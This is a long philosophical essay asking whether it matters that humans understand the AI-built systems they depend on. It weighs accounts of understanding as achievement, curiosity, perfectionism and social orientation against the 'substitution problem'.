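Ross also limited his ranking of knowledge above pleasure to knowledge that fulfils a desire to know, according to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He did not think knowledge was better than pleasure when considered as a mere condition of the intellect. A doctor who had always wondered how a drug worked would therefore gain something better than pleasure by finding out, but a student who memorised the same explanation for an exam would not.

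In *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), Ross replaced knowledge on his list with intellectual and aesthetic activities. If these activities are what matters, people in the opaque future might lose very little, because they could still study history, play chess, write poetry and argue about philosophy. One problem with this later view, which the encyclopedia credits to Robert Shaver, is that Ross could no longer say that an intellectual activity is better when it ends in knowledge. Someone who spent years building a brilliant but false theory of the immune system would then have done as well as someone who got it right.

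### When an explanation competes with a cure

Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that people could die if we insist on human understanding. If AI could cure a disease years sooner, why fund slower research that people can follow? They answer that once a treatment has worked in clinical trials, doctors can use it, labelled as not yet understood, and researchers can later work out why it works. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century on much the same basis.

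This answer deals with delays to the treatment itself, but researchers and computers explaining one cure can't look for another at the same time. Heidari and Mohseni's other replies appeal to risk and self-determination, which are much weaker reasons in a future that is already safe and in which people already choose their own goals. In that future, the value of understanding itself would have to be the main reason for using researchers and computers to explain one cure instead of looking for others.

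The loss might be smaller than the objection suggests. If AI systems are much better than people at finding cures, as Heidari and Mohseni assume for the sake of argument, then human scientists give up few discoveries by spending their careers on explanations. But a society that used half of its computers to turn AI-found cures into lessons people could follow might get its next cure much later, and patients would die while they waited.

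Heidari and Mohseni accept that speed should sometimes win. They propose an "urgent-need track", on which researchers could leave both the investigation and the interpretation of the results entirely to AI. They set four conditions:

- the stakes are exceptional
- the people affected, or their legitimate representatives, decide on it democratically
- the researchers disclose that they have set understanding aside
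- the results get priority when people later work on understanding them.

Accountable humans would still decide what the research was for.

This is a sensible compromise, but much depends on what counts as "exceptional". A new pandemic would surely qualify. Common cancers kill people every year without anyone declaring an emergency, and people who have them would gain just as much from a faster cure. If the exception covered these cancers, it would cover a large part of medicine, and research that people could understand would become unusual. If it did not, Heidari and Mohseni would have to tell those patients that understanding justified the delay. They leave the decision to a democratic process, which at least makes someone accountable for it, but voters would still have to judge how many lives an explanation is worth.

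The promise to explain the results later also matters, because it may be impossible to keep. A society that uses a cure now and understands it in twenty years has only postponed its understanding. But if the cure is inherently beyond human understanding, no explanation will come, and a society that chooses speed each time will reach the opaque future even though each choice was reasonable.

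## The argument that understanding is an achievement

Comparing two worlds can show that people prefer the one with more understanding, but it doesn't explain what is good about understanding. Duncan Pritchard, who invented the example of the boy and the house fire, thinks understanding is worth having because it is an achievement, like winning a chess tournament. Heidari and Mohseni appeal to the same idea in their intrinsic rationale for preserving human understanding.

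### Pritchard's premises

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An achievement is a success that a person owes to their own ability.
2. Achievements are valuable for their own sake.
3. Understanding why something is so is always an intellectual achievement.
4. So understanding is valuable for its own sake.

In *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, Whiting (2012) explains that Pritchard prefers a stricter definition of achievement than success through one's own ability. The person must also either overcome a significant obstacle or use a significant level of ability. Picking up a mug of tea, to use Whiting's example, is a success through ability but hardly an achievement. A beginner who solves a hard chess problem after an hour has overcome an obstacle, and a grandmaster who solves it at a glance has used a great deal of ability.

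Pritchard argues that achievements are valuable for their own sake by asking us to imagine two ways of reaching a goal that are equally good in practical terms. In one we merely succeed, and in the other our success is an achievement. He thinks we would prefer the achievement and would be right to. This probably depends on the goal. A chess player would rather win by playing well than because her opponent fell ill, but someone who wants a headache to stop may not care whether he deserves credit for stopping it.

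Pritchard thinks knowledge is often not an achievement because other people can supply it. In *The Value of Understanding*, Grimm (2011) describes Pritchard's example of a visitor to Chicago who asks a local where the Sears Tower is. The visitor learns where it is, but nearly all the credit belongs to the local. Pritchard makes a similar point about a novice archer who hits a target while an expert helps him aim and steadies his arm. Like the visitor, the boy whose house burned down gets his knowledge from someone else, but Pritchard thinks he would have to use his own abilities to understand the fire.

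Understanding also resembles achievement in how luck affects it. Suppose an archer hits the only target on the range that isn't behind an invisible force field. He was lucky to choose that target, but the shot is still an achievement. Now suppose a man asks a fire officer why his house burned down, unaware that everyone else in uniform nearby is an impostor who would have lied. Pritchard thinks the man came too close to error to know the cause, but still understands why the house burned down. Whiting grants this for the sake of argument and replies that a resemblance in one respect doesn't make all understanding an achievement.

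If Pritchard is right, a doctor in the opaque future is like the visitor to Chicago. She knows which pill to prescribe, but the credit for that knowledge is not hers, and her patients recover whether or not anyone has worked out why the pill cures them. She and everyone else would lack a large class of intellectual achievements.

### Pointless and wicked achievements

Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, point out that Pritchard claims only that achievements are valuable for their own sake other things being equal. The value of a particular achievement may therefore be negligible, non-existent or negative. Possible examples are correctly counting the blades of grass on a lawn, which means overcoming a considerable obstacle, and organising a genocide, which may take considerable ability.

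This reply is reasonable for the genocide, where the harm to the victims overwhelms any value in the organiser's skill. It works less well for counting the grass on a lawn, which does no harm. If the count is still worthless, being an achievement can't be worth much by itself.

The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives a fuller account of why achievements matter. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) defines an achievement as a difficult process that someone carries out competently and that ends in a product. The product may be worthless, as being on top of Everest is. Climbing Everest is still an achievement, unlike getting there by helicopter, which is easy. Difficulty varies from person to person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. Bradford thinks that people exercise their will when they do something difficult and their reason when they do it competently,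 and that exercising both is good for human beings. According to a review of her book *Achievement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she also thinks will and reason are worth more when people use them together, which makes an achievement an organic whole of the kind Moore described.

Bradford can accept that the grass-counter has done something of value. She says much the same about washing clothes with a basin and washboard, which would be an achievement because it is difficult. People bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, which suggests they find some difficult things worth doing for their own sake. But they have little reason to wash clothes by hand, because they could spend the time on more valuable achievements.

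But some achievements seem to take little effort. The review describes a poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, without practice or willpower. Bradford's emphasis on effort also seems to imply that if one immunologist sees at once how a vaccine works and another needs a year of struggle, what the slower one did is more valuable. That may be fair to the slower immunologist's character, but it is a strange way to measure the value of understanding a vaccine.

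### Understanding that comes easily

Whiting's main examples are from ordinary life. A gardener sees slugs on his lettuces and understands why the plants are failing. A father watches his son knock over a glass and understands why there is milk on the floor. Neither man overcomes an obstacle or uses much ability. Carter and Gordon add the example of a woman who works out that her tumble-dryer has stopped because somebody unplugged it.

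Pritchard accepts that understanding can come easily, but thinks that even then it draws on significant ability. For example, an expert may grasp a new explanation in her field almost immediately because she already knows so much. Whiting replies that if noticing the slugs takes significant ability, the standard is so low that picking up a mug of tea may meet it too, and that if the standard is higher, the gardener understands his lettuces without achieving anything.

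Whiting also doubts that ability is enough for an achievement when a task presents no challenge. He imagines the golfer Tiger Woods sinking his hundredth long putt in a row with a casual swing. Sinking a hundred in a row may be an achievement, but it is less clear that sinking the last one is, if Woods finds it effortless.

Carter and Gordon think these cases show that Pritchard looked for value in the wrong kind of understanding. They compare two people who understand why a house burned down. Forrest, a novice fire officer, notices faulty wiring, which his course covered in its first days. A leading scientist has studied the chemistry of fires, and her team has examined the wiring and photographs of the flames. Forrest can say little more than that faulty wiring causes fires. The scientist understands a whole subject, so she can answer many more "what if" questions and see where new evidence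 fits. Carter and Gordon argue that this rich understanding of a subject has special value, and that an explanation of a single event has it only when it is based on such understanding.

This repair weakens Pritchard's argument but doesn't much weaken the case for the understood future. People in the opaque future can still explain why a tumble-dryer has stopped working. They can't explain medicines and power grids, which are more like the scientist's subject. But a doctor who learned one isolated fact about each of a thousand pills would be in Forrest's position with every pill, and Carter and Gordon would see little special value in that. They would want her to understand the immune system well enough to work out for herself what a new pill might do.

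### Learning from a good teacher

In another of Whiting's examples, the gardener's son tells him that slugs are eating the lettuces. The gardener now understands, but his son did the work. Grimm makes the same objection with an adult who, like the boy's father, understands as soon as the fire chief tells him the cause. If the chief had wrongly blamed a cigarette, the adult would have accepted that just as readily.

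This objection matters more for the future than the one about easy understanding. If AI systems find the cures, people will probably also learn how the cures work from AI systems, or from teachers who learned it that way. If understanding gained in this way is not an achievement, the understood future might contain few achievements that the opaque future lacks.

Grimm offers Pritchard a partial defence. When the chief explains the fire, the chief deserves the credit for the explanation being true, but the listener deserves the credit for grasping it. Grimm also sees two problems with this defence. First, in Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads an enslaved boy through a geometrical proof one step at a time, and even the boy's grasp of the proof seems to be more Socrates' doing than his own. Second, if grasping an explanation is enough for an achievement, then believing what the evidence supports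 may be one too, which would make achievements so common that understanding would no longer be special.

The amount of help surely matters. A student who spends three years learning immunology has done a great deal, however good her lecturers were, but the better the teaching, the less she has to do for herself. In the review of Bradford's book, a magic pill gives someone the knowledge that another person gained by writing a dissertation, and the writing counts as an extra value that the pill can't supply. Suppose a pill gave doctors a complete grasp of the immune system. They could answer every question that today's best immunologists can, and many more. If the achievement argument is right, the doctors would have gained almost nothing of value in itself. If that seems wrong, at least part of the value of understanding must come from something other than achievement.

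Whiting reaches the same conclusion by a more general argument. Whether something is an achievement depends on how it came about, so the value of an achievement belongs to *coming* to understand, not to understanding itself. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but sitting on the summit afterwards is not, even if climbing is the only way to get there. Making the world's largest rubber-band ball is also an achievement, but that doesn't make the ball valuable. Whiting agrees that understanding is valuable, but thinks philosophers should explain its value in another way. He admits his argument is not decisive.

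Pritchard might answer that a person who understands something keeps using the ability, whereas a climber on the summit has stopped climbing. If Alison Hills is right that understanding consists of abilities, a doctor exercises hers whenever she explains a disease to a patient or works out what a new symptom means. This is a good reply for hard cases, but by the hundredth similar patient, the explanation may be as effortless as one of Woods's putts.

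### Exercising reason

Bradford's account is a form of perfectionism, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle and that Thomas Hurka defended in his 1993 book *Perfectionism*. Perfectionists hold that a good human life consists in developing and exercising the capacities most characteristic of human beings. Reason is the usual example, and Bradford adds the will. She explains that many philosophers only list the things that make a life go well, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Perfectionists also try to identify what these things have in common, and their answer is that each involves exercising human capacities excellently.

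A perfectionist can value understanding even when it was easy to acquire. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle suggested that people who already know spend their time more pleasantly than people still inquiring. The doctors who took the magic pill did nothing impressive to get their understanding, but they could exercise their reason for the rest of their lives by using it. On this view, Whiting's question about how a person came to understand matters less than how that person goes on to use the understanding.

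The weak point of perfectionism is its choice of capacities. Humans are also unusually good at lying and holding grudges, and nobody thinks a life goes better for more of either. A perfectionist has to explain why reason counts and deceit does not. If the explanation is that reasoning is good and lying is bad, the theory rests mostly on that judgment rather than on human nature.

AI makes the appeal to human nature more important. *Artificial achievements* (2023) argues that the Go program AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had all the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's account, and that the achievement was the AI system's own. By that standard, a future in which AI systems solve one hard problem after another in ways no human understands would be full of achievements. A perfectionist can reply that those achievements lack the value of human ones because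 they don't exercise human capacities. This gives people a reason to keep thinking for themselves even if machines are better at it. Hadari and Koberda similarly argue that the value of intellectual life in general can't rest on people being indispensable to producing knowledge, and that human flourishing is a stronger foundation.

On a perfectionist view, people in the opaque future have lost opportunities to reason well about medicine, engineering and any other field that has become opaque. How bad this is depends on what else is left for them to reason about.

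Grimm suggests another explanation, that the mind of a person who understands something mirrors the world more deeply because it has taken on the structure of the thing itself. A student who takes her teacher's word that force equals mass times acceleration believes something true, but a student who understands the law can also see how the acceleration would change if the force doubled or the mass halved.

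This view avoids several of the earlier problems. It applies to the state of understanding, so it doesn't matter whether a person struggled or took a pill. It also explains why a brilliant but false theory is worth less than a true one, though both may exercise reason equally well. In the opaque future, no human mind would mirror the workings of the medicines and power grids that people depend on. But while Grimm finds it almost beyond doubt that people value understanding for helping them predict and control things, he is less sure that they value the mirroring for its own sake.

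### Satisfying curiosity

Jonathan Kvanvig also ranks understanding above knowledge, but for a different reason. He argued in 2003 that knowledge is worth no more than its parts, such as true belief and justification, whereas understanding is worth more than its parts. He has since suggested that the value of understanding comes from curiosity. People who are curious about a subject want the pieces to fit together, and when they do, an "aha" moment brings the inquiry to a proper close. A single fact rarely has this effect. For example, a curious patient who is told that her pill works will probably start asking questions.

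Grimm raises two difficulties for Kvanvig's explanation. It may be backwards, since people might want to make sense of the world because it is good to do so, and not the other way round. People can also have an "aha" moment when they are wrong, as doctors did when they blamed melancholy on black bile and astrologers do when they link someone's misfortunes to the stars. Grimm thinks people want to make sense of things and not merely to feel that they have, so the astrologer ought to keep looking. He allows that the feeling may have some value of its own, even when the person is wrong.

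If curiosity is the source of the value, the opaque future is bad for people who wonder how things work and can never find out. Grimm speaks of a natural desire to make sense of things. If that desire is natural, each new generation of children would keep asking why their medicine makes them better, long after adults had given up. But on this account, the loss could easily be repaired in ways that seem wrong. An AI system could satisfy the children with a false story, or a drug could remove their curiosity about medicine and leave them curious about everything else. Anyone who thinks something would still be missing must believe that understanding has value beyond satisfying curiosity.

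### Discovering and understanding

For most of history, people had to understand a good deal about nature to discover more about it. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) observes that philosophers of science could therefore treat discovery and understanding as a single human practice. If AI systems make the discoveries, discovery can happen without human understanding, and people still have to work out what a result means and why it matters.

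In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, mourns the loss of discovery. He compares today's researchers to Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott, who raced to the South Pole shortly before motors ended their kind of exploration. Scott arrived a month after Amundsen and was devastated not to be first. Worthwhile discoveries are scarce in the same way, because nobody can be the first to discover what someone else already has. If AI systems make all of them, no human will be able to live a life of discovery.

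Lederman nevertheless thinks a discovery matters for what it brings about, including the discoverer's joy and the understanding itself, rather than for being first. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he still saved all those people. Lederman believes some understanding is plausibly good in its own right, even if someone or something else reached it first.

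Pritchard and Bradford can agree that climbing Everest has been an achievement for many people since Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top, because it is still difficult. A student who works through a proof that an AI system found years ago may likewise have to overcome real obstacles. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) proposes making human understanding a goal from the outset when building AI systems, even for tasks where the AI produces and checks its results more reliably than people could.

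Lederman finds little personal comfort in this. He was "trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it", and he sympathises with Lee Sedol, who retired from professional Go. Karlan writes in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence* that Lee blamed programs like AlphaGo for sapping his will to play. But Lederman suspects that a later culture will revise the values he and Lee hold. He notes that chess is more popular than ever, decades after a computer beat Garry Kasparov. He also thinks people can reasonably grieve for something even when the world is better without it, as villagers in the Italian Alps may grieve for a dying dialect without wanting their old poverty back.

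Lederman's grief over discovery is no reason to prefer the understood future, since AI makes the discoveries in both futures, but another of his fears does bear on the choice. He can't follow every detail of the best work of his time, but he understands enough to feel part of a joint human effort. He worries that the work of future AI systems would be as alien to him as ours is to a cockroach. People in the understood future could still feel part of the effort, at least with the systems that some of them can explain, while in the opaque future they could only watch much of the most important work.

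### Something demanding to understand

Imagine a woman in the opaque future who takes pills that neither she nor anyone else understands. She spends thirty years learning how galaxies form. The work is difficult and she does it well, so Pritchard and Bradford would both call it an achievement. It exercises her reason as fully as Hurka could ask and answers questions she has had since childhood. Her mind mirrors a large part of the universe.

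By every standard considered here, her intellectual life has gone very well. Understanding a galaxy is no shallower than understanding a power grid, and the galaxy may well be harder to understand. Lederman even suggests that understanding how penicillin works may be valuable mainly for what it enabled Fleming and others to do, while truths about mathematics or the nature of our existence are better candidates for being worth understanding in themselves.

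A defender of the understood future could reply that the astronomer would be even better off if she understood both galaxies and pills. But she would have to give up years of astronomy to study pharmacology, and these arguments don't imply that she would gain from that.

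## Whether people need to understand the systems they live by, or only something

If no human understood the AI-built systems people live by, an astronomer could still understand galaxies, though not her own pills. Her neighbours could understand Roman history, the cello, chess openings, Darwin and one another. If understanding is valuable in itself, such a future would still offer more of it than anyone could gain in a lifetime. Anyone who prefers a future in which people understand these systems therefore needs to explain what a future without that understanding lacks.

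We can call this the substitution problem. Someone allergic to oranges can get her vitamin C from peppers and be just as healthy. If understanding works like vitamin C, any good source will do, and a person with three thousand free evenings may as well spend them studying galaxies as the power grid. A defender of the understood future has to show that understanding works more like friendship. A man whose oldest friend has died can make a new friend, but the new friend doesn't replace everything he lost.

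A good argument that people need to understand the systems they live by has to apply to those systems in particular, not to every worthwhile subject. It has to hold even when the systems are safe. It also has to give a reason to want understanding itself, since what we really want may be something that usually comes with it, such as fair treatment.

### What matters most in a life

Perhaps understanding counts for more when its object is important. The more promising version of this idea is that people have a special reason to understand whatever shapes their own lives. Defining importance as depth doesn't help, because galaxies are deep too, and the workings of a particular grid may be a mass of details that Hurka would rank closer to facts about blades of grass.

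Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, doesn't mind that people barely understand their LED screens or drive cars without knowing how they work, but he objects when they can't understand decisions that affect their lives, such as who gets a job. His example is a plan by Iran's science ministry to use AI in recruiting university staff, which an official said would prevent arbitrary judgements. Khalili replies that applicants need to know the criteria to judge whether the process is fair. He also thinks that people who get used to accepting such decisions without asking for reasons will become worse at noticing what matters morally.

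But Khalili only asks that people have what he calls qualitative understanding, which means knowing what using a technology will do to their lives. They don't have to understand the computations, so people in the opaque future could have a great deal of qualitative understanding.

It also matters what we mean by "shaping" a life. Shakespeare died in 1616, twelve years before William Harvey published his account of how blood circulates. Shakespeare's life depended on his circulation at every moment, yet few people would say that it went noticeably worse because he didn't understand it. Knowing the facts would have left his friendships and his plays much as they were. A woman who doesn't know that her husband married her for her money is in a different position, because the facts about her marriage bear on what she should feel and do. If she found out, she would see the last twenty years differently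 and have to decide whether to stay. In a safe future, the chemistry of a pill looks more like the facts about Shakespeare's circulation.

Illness can seem an exception. Parents whose child has died of a rare disease may badly want to know the cause, even if no other child is at risk. They may partly want to hear that they didn't bring it on, and a doctor could truthfully tell them that without being able to explain the disease. If they would still want the explanation after hearing this, they seem to value it for itself. But they want to understand what happened to their child, and it's hard to imagine anyone wanting as badly to know why an ordinary pill worked.

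A better case for the importance of understanding these systems starts from the subjects, such as history, that people in the opaque future could supposedly still study. A historian there could explain the fall of Rome but might not be able to explain her own century. If she asked why hunger disappeared in her grandparents' time, she might learn that an AI system reorganised farming and that nobody knows why the new arrangement worked. Economists would have the same problem. People who didn't understand the systems would therefore understand less about their own society, and knowing Roman history is a poor replacement for that.

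Historians have worked with such gaps in their explanations before. Thucydides caught the plague that struck Athens in 430 BC, but he left its causes for others to discuss. He described the symptoms and how the citizens behaved as law and custom broke down, and readers still learn a lot about Athens from him. The gaps would be larger in the opaque future, because AI systems would cause much more of what happened, but historians could still explain what people had wanted, feared and chosen.

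This answer gives people a reason to want understanding for its own sake, and to want to understand these systems in particular. The reason is strongest for systems that steer a whole society, such as those that run its economy, and weak for a pill, unless the pill changes the course of history.

### Finding one's way in society

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *Freedom at Work*, imagines an unjust society with a few trustworthy oracles. One of them predicts that the society will become just within five years, and it does. A central algorithm now distributes benefits and burdens and administers the laws, but it is too complex for anyone except the oracles to understand. People know their society is just, but they don't know why. Vredenburgh thinks many of us will still find something objectionable about this society, even if we suppose it is perfectly just.

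Vredenburgh explains this with an idea from Hegel, who thought that people are fully free only if they can see their social world as worth endorsing and so be at home in it. Everyone has some attitude towards the institutions around them, from identifying with them to rejecting them. She calls this attitude a practical orientation, and it is appropriate if it fits what the institutions are really like. To reach an appropriate orientation by more than luck or habit, people need to understand why their institutions are good or bad.

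In compulsory schooling, for example, a pupil who understands why it is good for children to spend so much time at school can relate to her teachers and lessons more freely than one who just turns up. She can also work out what being a good student requires when the rules don't say. If the school system keeps poor children poor, understanding how gives her grounds to oppose it. Vredenburgh compares this to finding out that a supposed friend is only using you. The truth is unwelcome, but it lets you take the right attitude to the friendship.

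She argues that explanations of this kind have final value in Korsgaard's sense, meaning that they are valuable as ends, because having them is part of being oriented rather than a tool for orienting oneself. But their value comes from the value of relating to one's society in the right way, and only arises in a society with a fairly complex economy. They resemble Princess Diana's dress, which is valued for its own sake but only because of its connection to her.

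Of all the answers to the substitution problem, this one gives the clearest case of a value that belongs to understanding and that knowledge of galaxies can't supply. An astronomer who has no idea what her society's institutions are for is badly oriented, however much she knows about the sky. But people can ask several different questions about the same system, and a future run on AI-built systems that no one understands would leave only some of them unanswered.

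| Question about a power grid | Who could answer it in the opaque future |
|---|---|
| What is the grid for, and does it treat people fairly? | Anyone who studies its goals and results |
| Who loses power first in a shortage? | Anyone who knows the rule, if people can state it |
| Why does this arrangement of lines work so well? | Nobody |

Vredenburgh's argument gives people a strong reason to want an answer about purpose and fairness, but hardly any reason to want one about how the lines are arranged. She says much the same. If it is wrong for a person's freedom before trial to depend on money, nobody needs to know how an algorithm set a particular bail. But people sometimes do need to know a system's rules. After Indiana automated its welfare system, the number of applications it denied doubled to more than a million in three years. The system labelled any mistake in the paperwork a "failure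 to cooperate", and applicants lost their benefits within a month. Someone who knew that rule could see, without reading any code, that the system was punishing poor people.

People can also be badly oriented when the technology is simple. Vredenburgh describes Ayesha, a gig worker in Hyderabad who compares two photographs of an Uber driver to decide whether they show the same man, who may just have shaved off his beard. Her task is easy to understand. But workers who label pictures for similar platforms may not know that they are building a database, let alone what it is for. They need to know what their work contributes to, and they would not learn that from an explanation of the software.

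So the oracle society is objectionable if its citizens can't say what makes it just. If they can see that the algorithm shares burdens equally and protects everyone's liberties, they can explain why it is just, even though nobody can follow how it works. Vredenburgh might answer that some systems will be so complex that people can't grasp their rules or effects even in general terms. That would be a serious loss, much greater than not knowing how a safe medicine works.

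Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* makes a more practical case. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to identify its weakest teachers, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Vredenburgh compares them to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who goes from arrest to execution without learning the charge or how the court works. She argues that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means they need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around those rules, and challenge mistakes and unfairness.

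Vredenburgh thinks that this interest arises in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and in which some have authority over others, rather than from human nature. Explanations are necessary to protect it, so their value here is instrumental. The argument also has little bearing on chemistry. Josef K. could have obeyed the law if he had known it, but a patient who understood a molecule still couldn't negotiate with it, and conforming to it wouldn't make the patient a better citizen.

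Others doubt that there is such a right. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that it would usually be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. Explanations are sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but Karlan and Kugelberg think such cases are too rare to support a general right. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar ones in science policy. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that people's reasons for wanting these explanations call for something that may be impossible to get from automated systems. These objections apply more to *The Right to Explanation* than to *Freedom at Work*. A society whose workings can't be explained to its members may violate no right of theirs, but they will still find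 it hard to know whether to endorse it.

### Being owed reasons

Josef K. could also have complained that the court treated him with contempt by refusing to explain its verdict, even if the verdict was correct. Perhaps people who live by systems that no human understands would suffer a milder form of the same disrespect.

In *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, Colaner (2022) argues that explanations are valuable in themselves because unexplainable systems can be dehumanising. He calls his three arguments for this the arguments from participation, knowledge and actualisation. As Khalili summarises them, unexplainable systems threaten people's ability to take part in decisions, to know how AI is influencing them, and to realise their potential by making decisions.

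Khalili objects that whether an explanation is good depends on how people use it. Terrorists who understand a system better may take a fuller part in their own decisions and realise more of their potential, but nobody should welcome that. The example shows that an explanation can do more harm than good, but not that explanations have no value of their own, just as a well-organised genocide doesn't show that achievement has none.

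A bigger problem for Colaner is that much participation would survive even if people lived by safe systems that nobody understood. The townspeople who vote on two power grids that nobody can explain still take part in the decision and know how each grid would affect them, so they have lost less than the word "dehumanising" suggests.

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, look instead at what people owe one another. Following Korsgaard, they hold that a moral duty has authority over everyone involved, so each side must be able to imagine changing places with the other. A shopkeeper who wants a bank to judge her loan application on its merits has to accept that the bank's employee could demand the same if he were the applicant. An AI system can't change places with either of them. If the employee follows a recommendation from a system he doesn't understand, the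 only reason he can give the shopkeeper is that the system recommended it. Brand and Nannini think he is then acting as the system's instrument.

Brand and Nannini's argument is about the relationship between the shopkeeper and the employee. They describe the moral value of explanation tools as instrumental, because the tools help people act on reasons they can share. If the shopkeeper and the employee could share good reasons without understanding the system, they would already have what matters.

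Even if no human understands how an AI-designed pill works, a doctor can often give a patient reasons for taking it that she would accept if she were the patient. She can say that 97 out of 100 people with the same disease recovered on it, that the side effects are mild, and that the alternative is surgery. Doctors who prescribe lithium are in much the same position, and they don't disrespect their patients by admitting that nobody fully knows how it works.

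The bank employee might similarly tell the shopkeeper that the system is right about 97 per cent of borrowers. She could reasonably find this insulting, because she wanted the bank to consider what she had done with her business and it has told her about other people. Being refused a loan involves being judged, unlike taking a pill. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that opaque systems sometimes violate duties of consideration, which decision-makers owe to the people they decide about. Such consideration seems closer to what the shopkeeper is missing. She would have less to complain about if the employee had read her application carefully, even if neither of them understood the bank's computers.

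*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) gathers several arguments for explanation that would hold even if it made no difference to the outcome. They appeal to autonomy, democratic legitimacy, and people's ability to steer their own lives. Buijsman accepts these arguments but denies that they rule out opaque AI. He concludes that people need only be able to explain the final decision.

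He gives the example of a health insurer that uses AI to screen claims. The system automatically pays the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore ask a person for the reasons. In another case, an AI system suggests which tests would most help doctors determine whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors make the diagnosis and can explain it from the test results, without mentioning the AI.

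These arrangements have a drawback if AI systems become much better than people at making the decisions. An insurer that requires a person to make any refusal might turn down more valid claims. Some claimants would prefer a correct decision without reasons to a mistaken one with an apology, and it isn't obvious that this would show too little self-respect.

Respect may well be valuable for more than its results, but people can show it to one another while using systems that none of them understand. Respect requires giving people reasons for decisions about them, and people can still give many of those reasons when the systems are opaque. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* adds that understanding alone doesn't make a decision legitimate. In Kafka's *The Trial*, a perfect explanation of the court's procedures would not have made Josef K.'s execution legitimate.

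### Feeling at home

In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), the sociologist Georg Simmel described a growing gap between what a culture has made and what its members can absorb into their own lives. Tools, transport, science and art had become far more refined, he thought, but individuals had not developed as much. He wondered how many factory workers understood the machines they worked with.

The gap would be wider in the opaque future, where even specialists would not understand the systems. But the understood future has a gap too, because a biologist's understanding of vaccines does not make her neighbour feel at home among them. AI also changes the nature of the gap. Simmel worried that people could become strangers to what human minds had made. If AI systems made the medicines and the grid, people would not be estranged from their own creations but would live among things humans had not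 made, more as their ancestors lived in nature.

Those ancestors seem to have managed. A farmer in 1400 didn't know why seeds sprout, why dough rises or what causes the tides, but he knew when to sow and which clouds meant rain. He could also feel that he belonged to the valley where he was born. Almost everyone who has ever lived lacked correct explanations for such things, so people don't seem to need them to be at home in the world.

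One reply is that the farmer thought he did have explanations. He believed that God sent the rain and that an excess of one bodily fluid made his wife ill. If these beliefs made him feel at home, then false explanations worked as well as true ones, and the feeling gives us no reason to value understanding. If he felt at home because everything around him was familiar, people who grow up with AI-built systems could come to feel the same way.

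A defender of the understood future might say that nature is a special case. Nobody designed the weather, so the farmer had no designer's purposes to approve or reject. Grids and laws serve some ends and not others, and we can sensibly ask whether to endorse those ends. This difference is real, but it concerns Vredenburgh's practical orientation, which mostly depends on understanding what a system is for.

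In *Automation and Utopia*, the legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher (2019) argues that automation makes the world more opaque and could bring in an era of "techno-superstition", in which people respond to machines with rituals and an illusion of control. He lists this among five threats to human flourishing. In the 1940s, the psychologist B. F. Skinner fed hungry pigeons at intervals unrelated to what they did. Several began to repeat whatever they had happened to be doing when the food arrived, such as turning in circles. People who trade dubious tips for raising a credit score may be doing something similar.

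Superstition is bad in ways that don't depend on its results. People who dance for rain believe something false about the world and about their own power over it. But ignorance doesn't have to lead to superstition, since a patient can take an unexplained pill because it works, without believing anything false about it.

The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's observations in the Trobriand Islands also help to separate superstition from ignorance. The islanders used elaborate magic when they fished in the open sea, where the catch was uncertain and the work was dangerous, but none in the calm lagoon, where they could rely on their method. They had no scientific theory of fish in either place. If uncertainty and danger encourage superstition, a future with reliable medicines might contain less of it than the present. Danaher's worry would apply better to systems that score, rank and reward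 people in ways they can't predict. Predictable rules would help even if the mechanism stayed opaque.

Danaher also fears that people will become what he calls moral patients, who receive well-being passively and no longer act to change the world. Even an engineer who understood every cable in the grid would suffer this loss of agency if they had nothing left to decide or do.

### Taking part, and leaving room for others

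Hadari and Koberda accept that people might find plenty of substitutes, but ask what would be good about them. They imagine a future in which no human could ever understand the newest results in mathematics, even with a superintelligent AI as a teacher. People could still learn older mathematics and explore questions of their own, though AI systems would already know the answers or could find them faster.

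Hadari and Koberda think this would still be worth doing. Like the perfectionists, they count using one's powers of thought, imagination and judgement as part of human flourishing, which they regard as an end in itself. A student who works out why there are infinitely many primes uses those powers, even though Euclid proved it more than two thousand years ago. The value of taking part in intellectual life therefore doesn't depend on adding to what humanity knows.

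This makes the value non-instrumental, but it also makes it easier to substitute one subject for another. A student can develop her judgement by studying Euclid, evolution or the causes of the First World War, without ever learning how the grid works. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* also includes curiosity and taking part in an intellectual culture among the reasons to pursue understanding as an end in itself, and people can find both in many fields.

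Hadari and Koberda also argue that a community has lost a form of intellectual autonomy if it depends entirely on systems that it can't question, scrutinise, replace or govern, even if those systems are extremely reliable. They don't object to relying on AI in itself, and they accept that everyone relies on colleagues, books and instruments. Their argument borrows from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that to be free is to live without a master. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could stop being kind.

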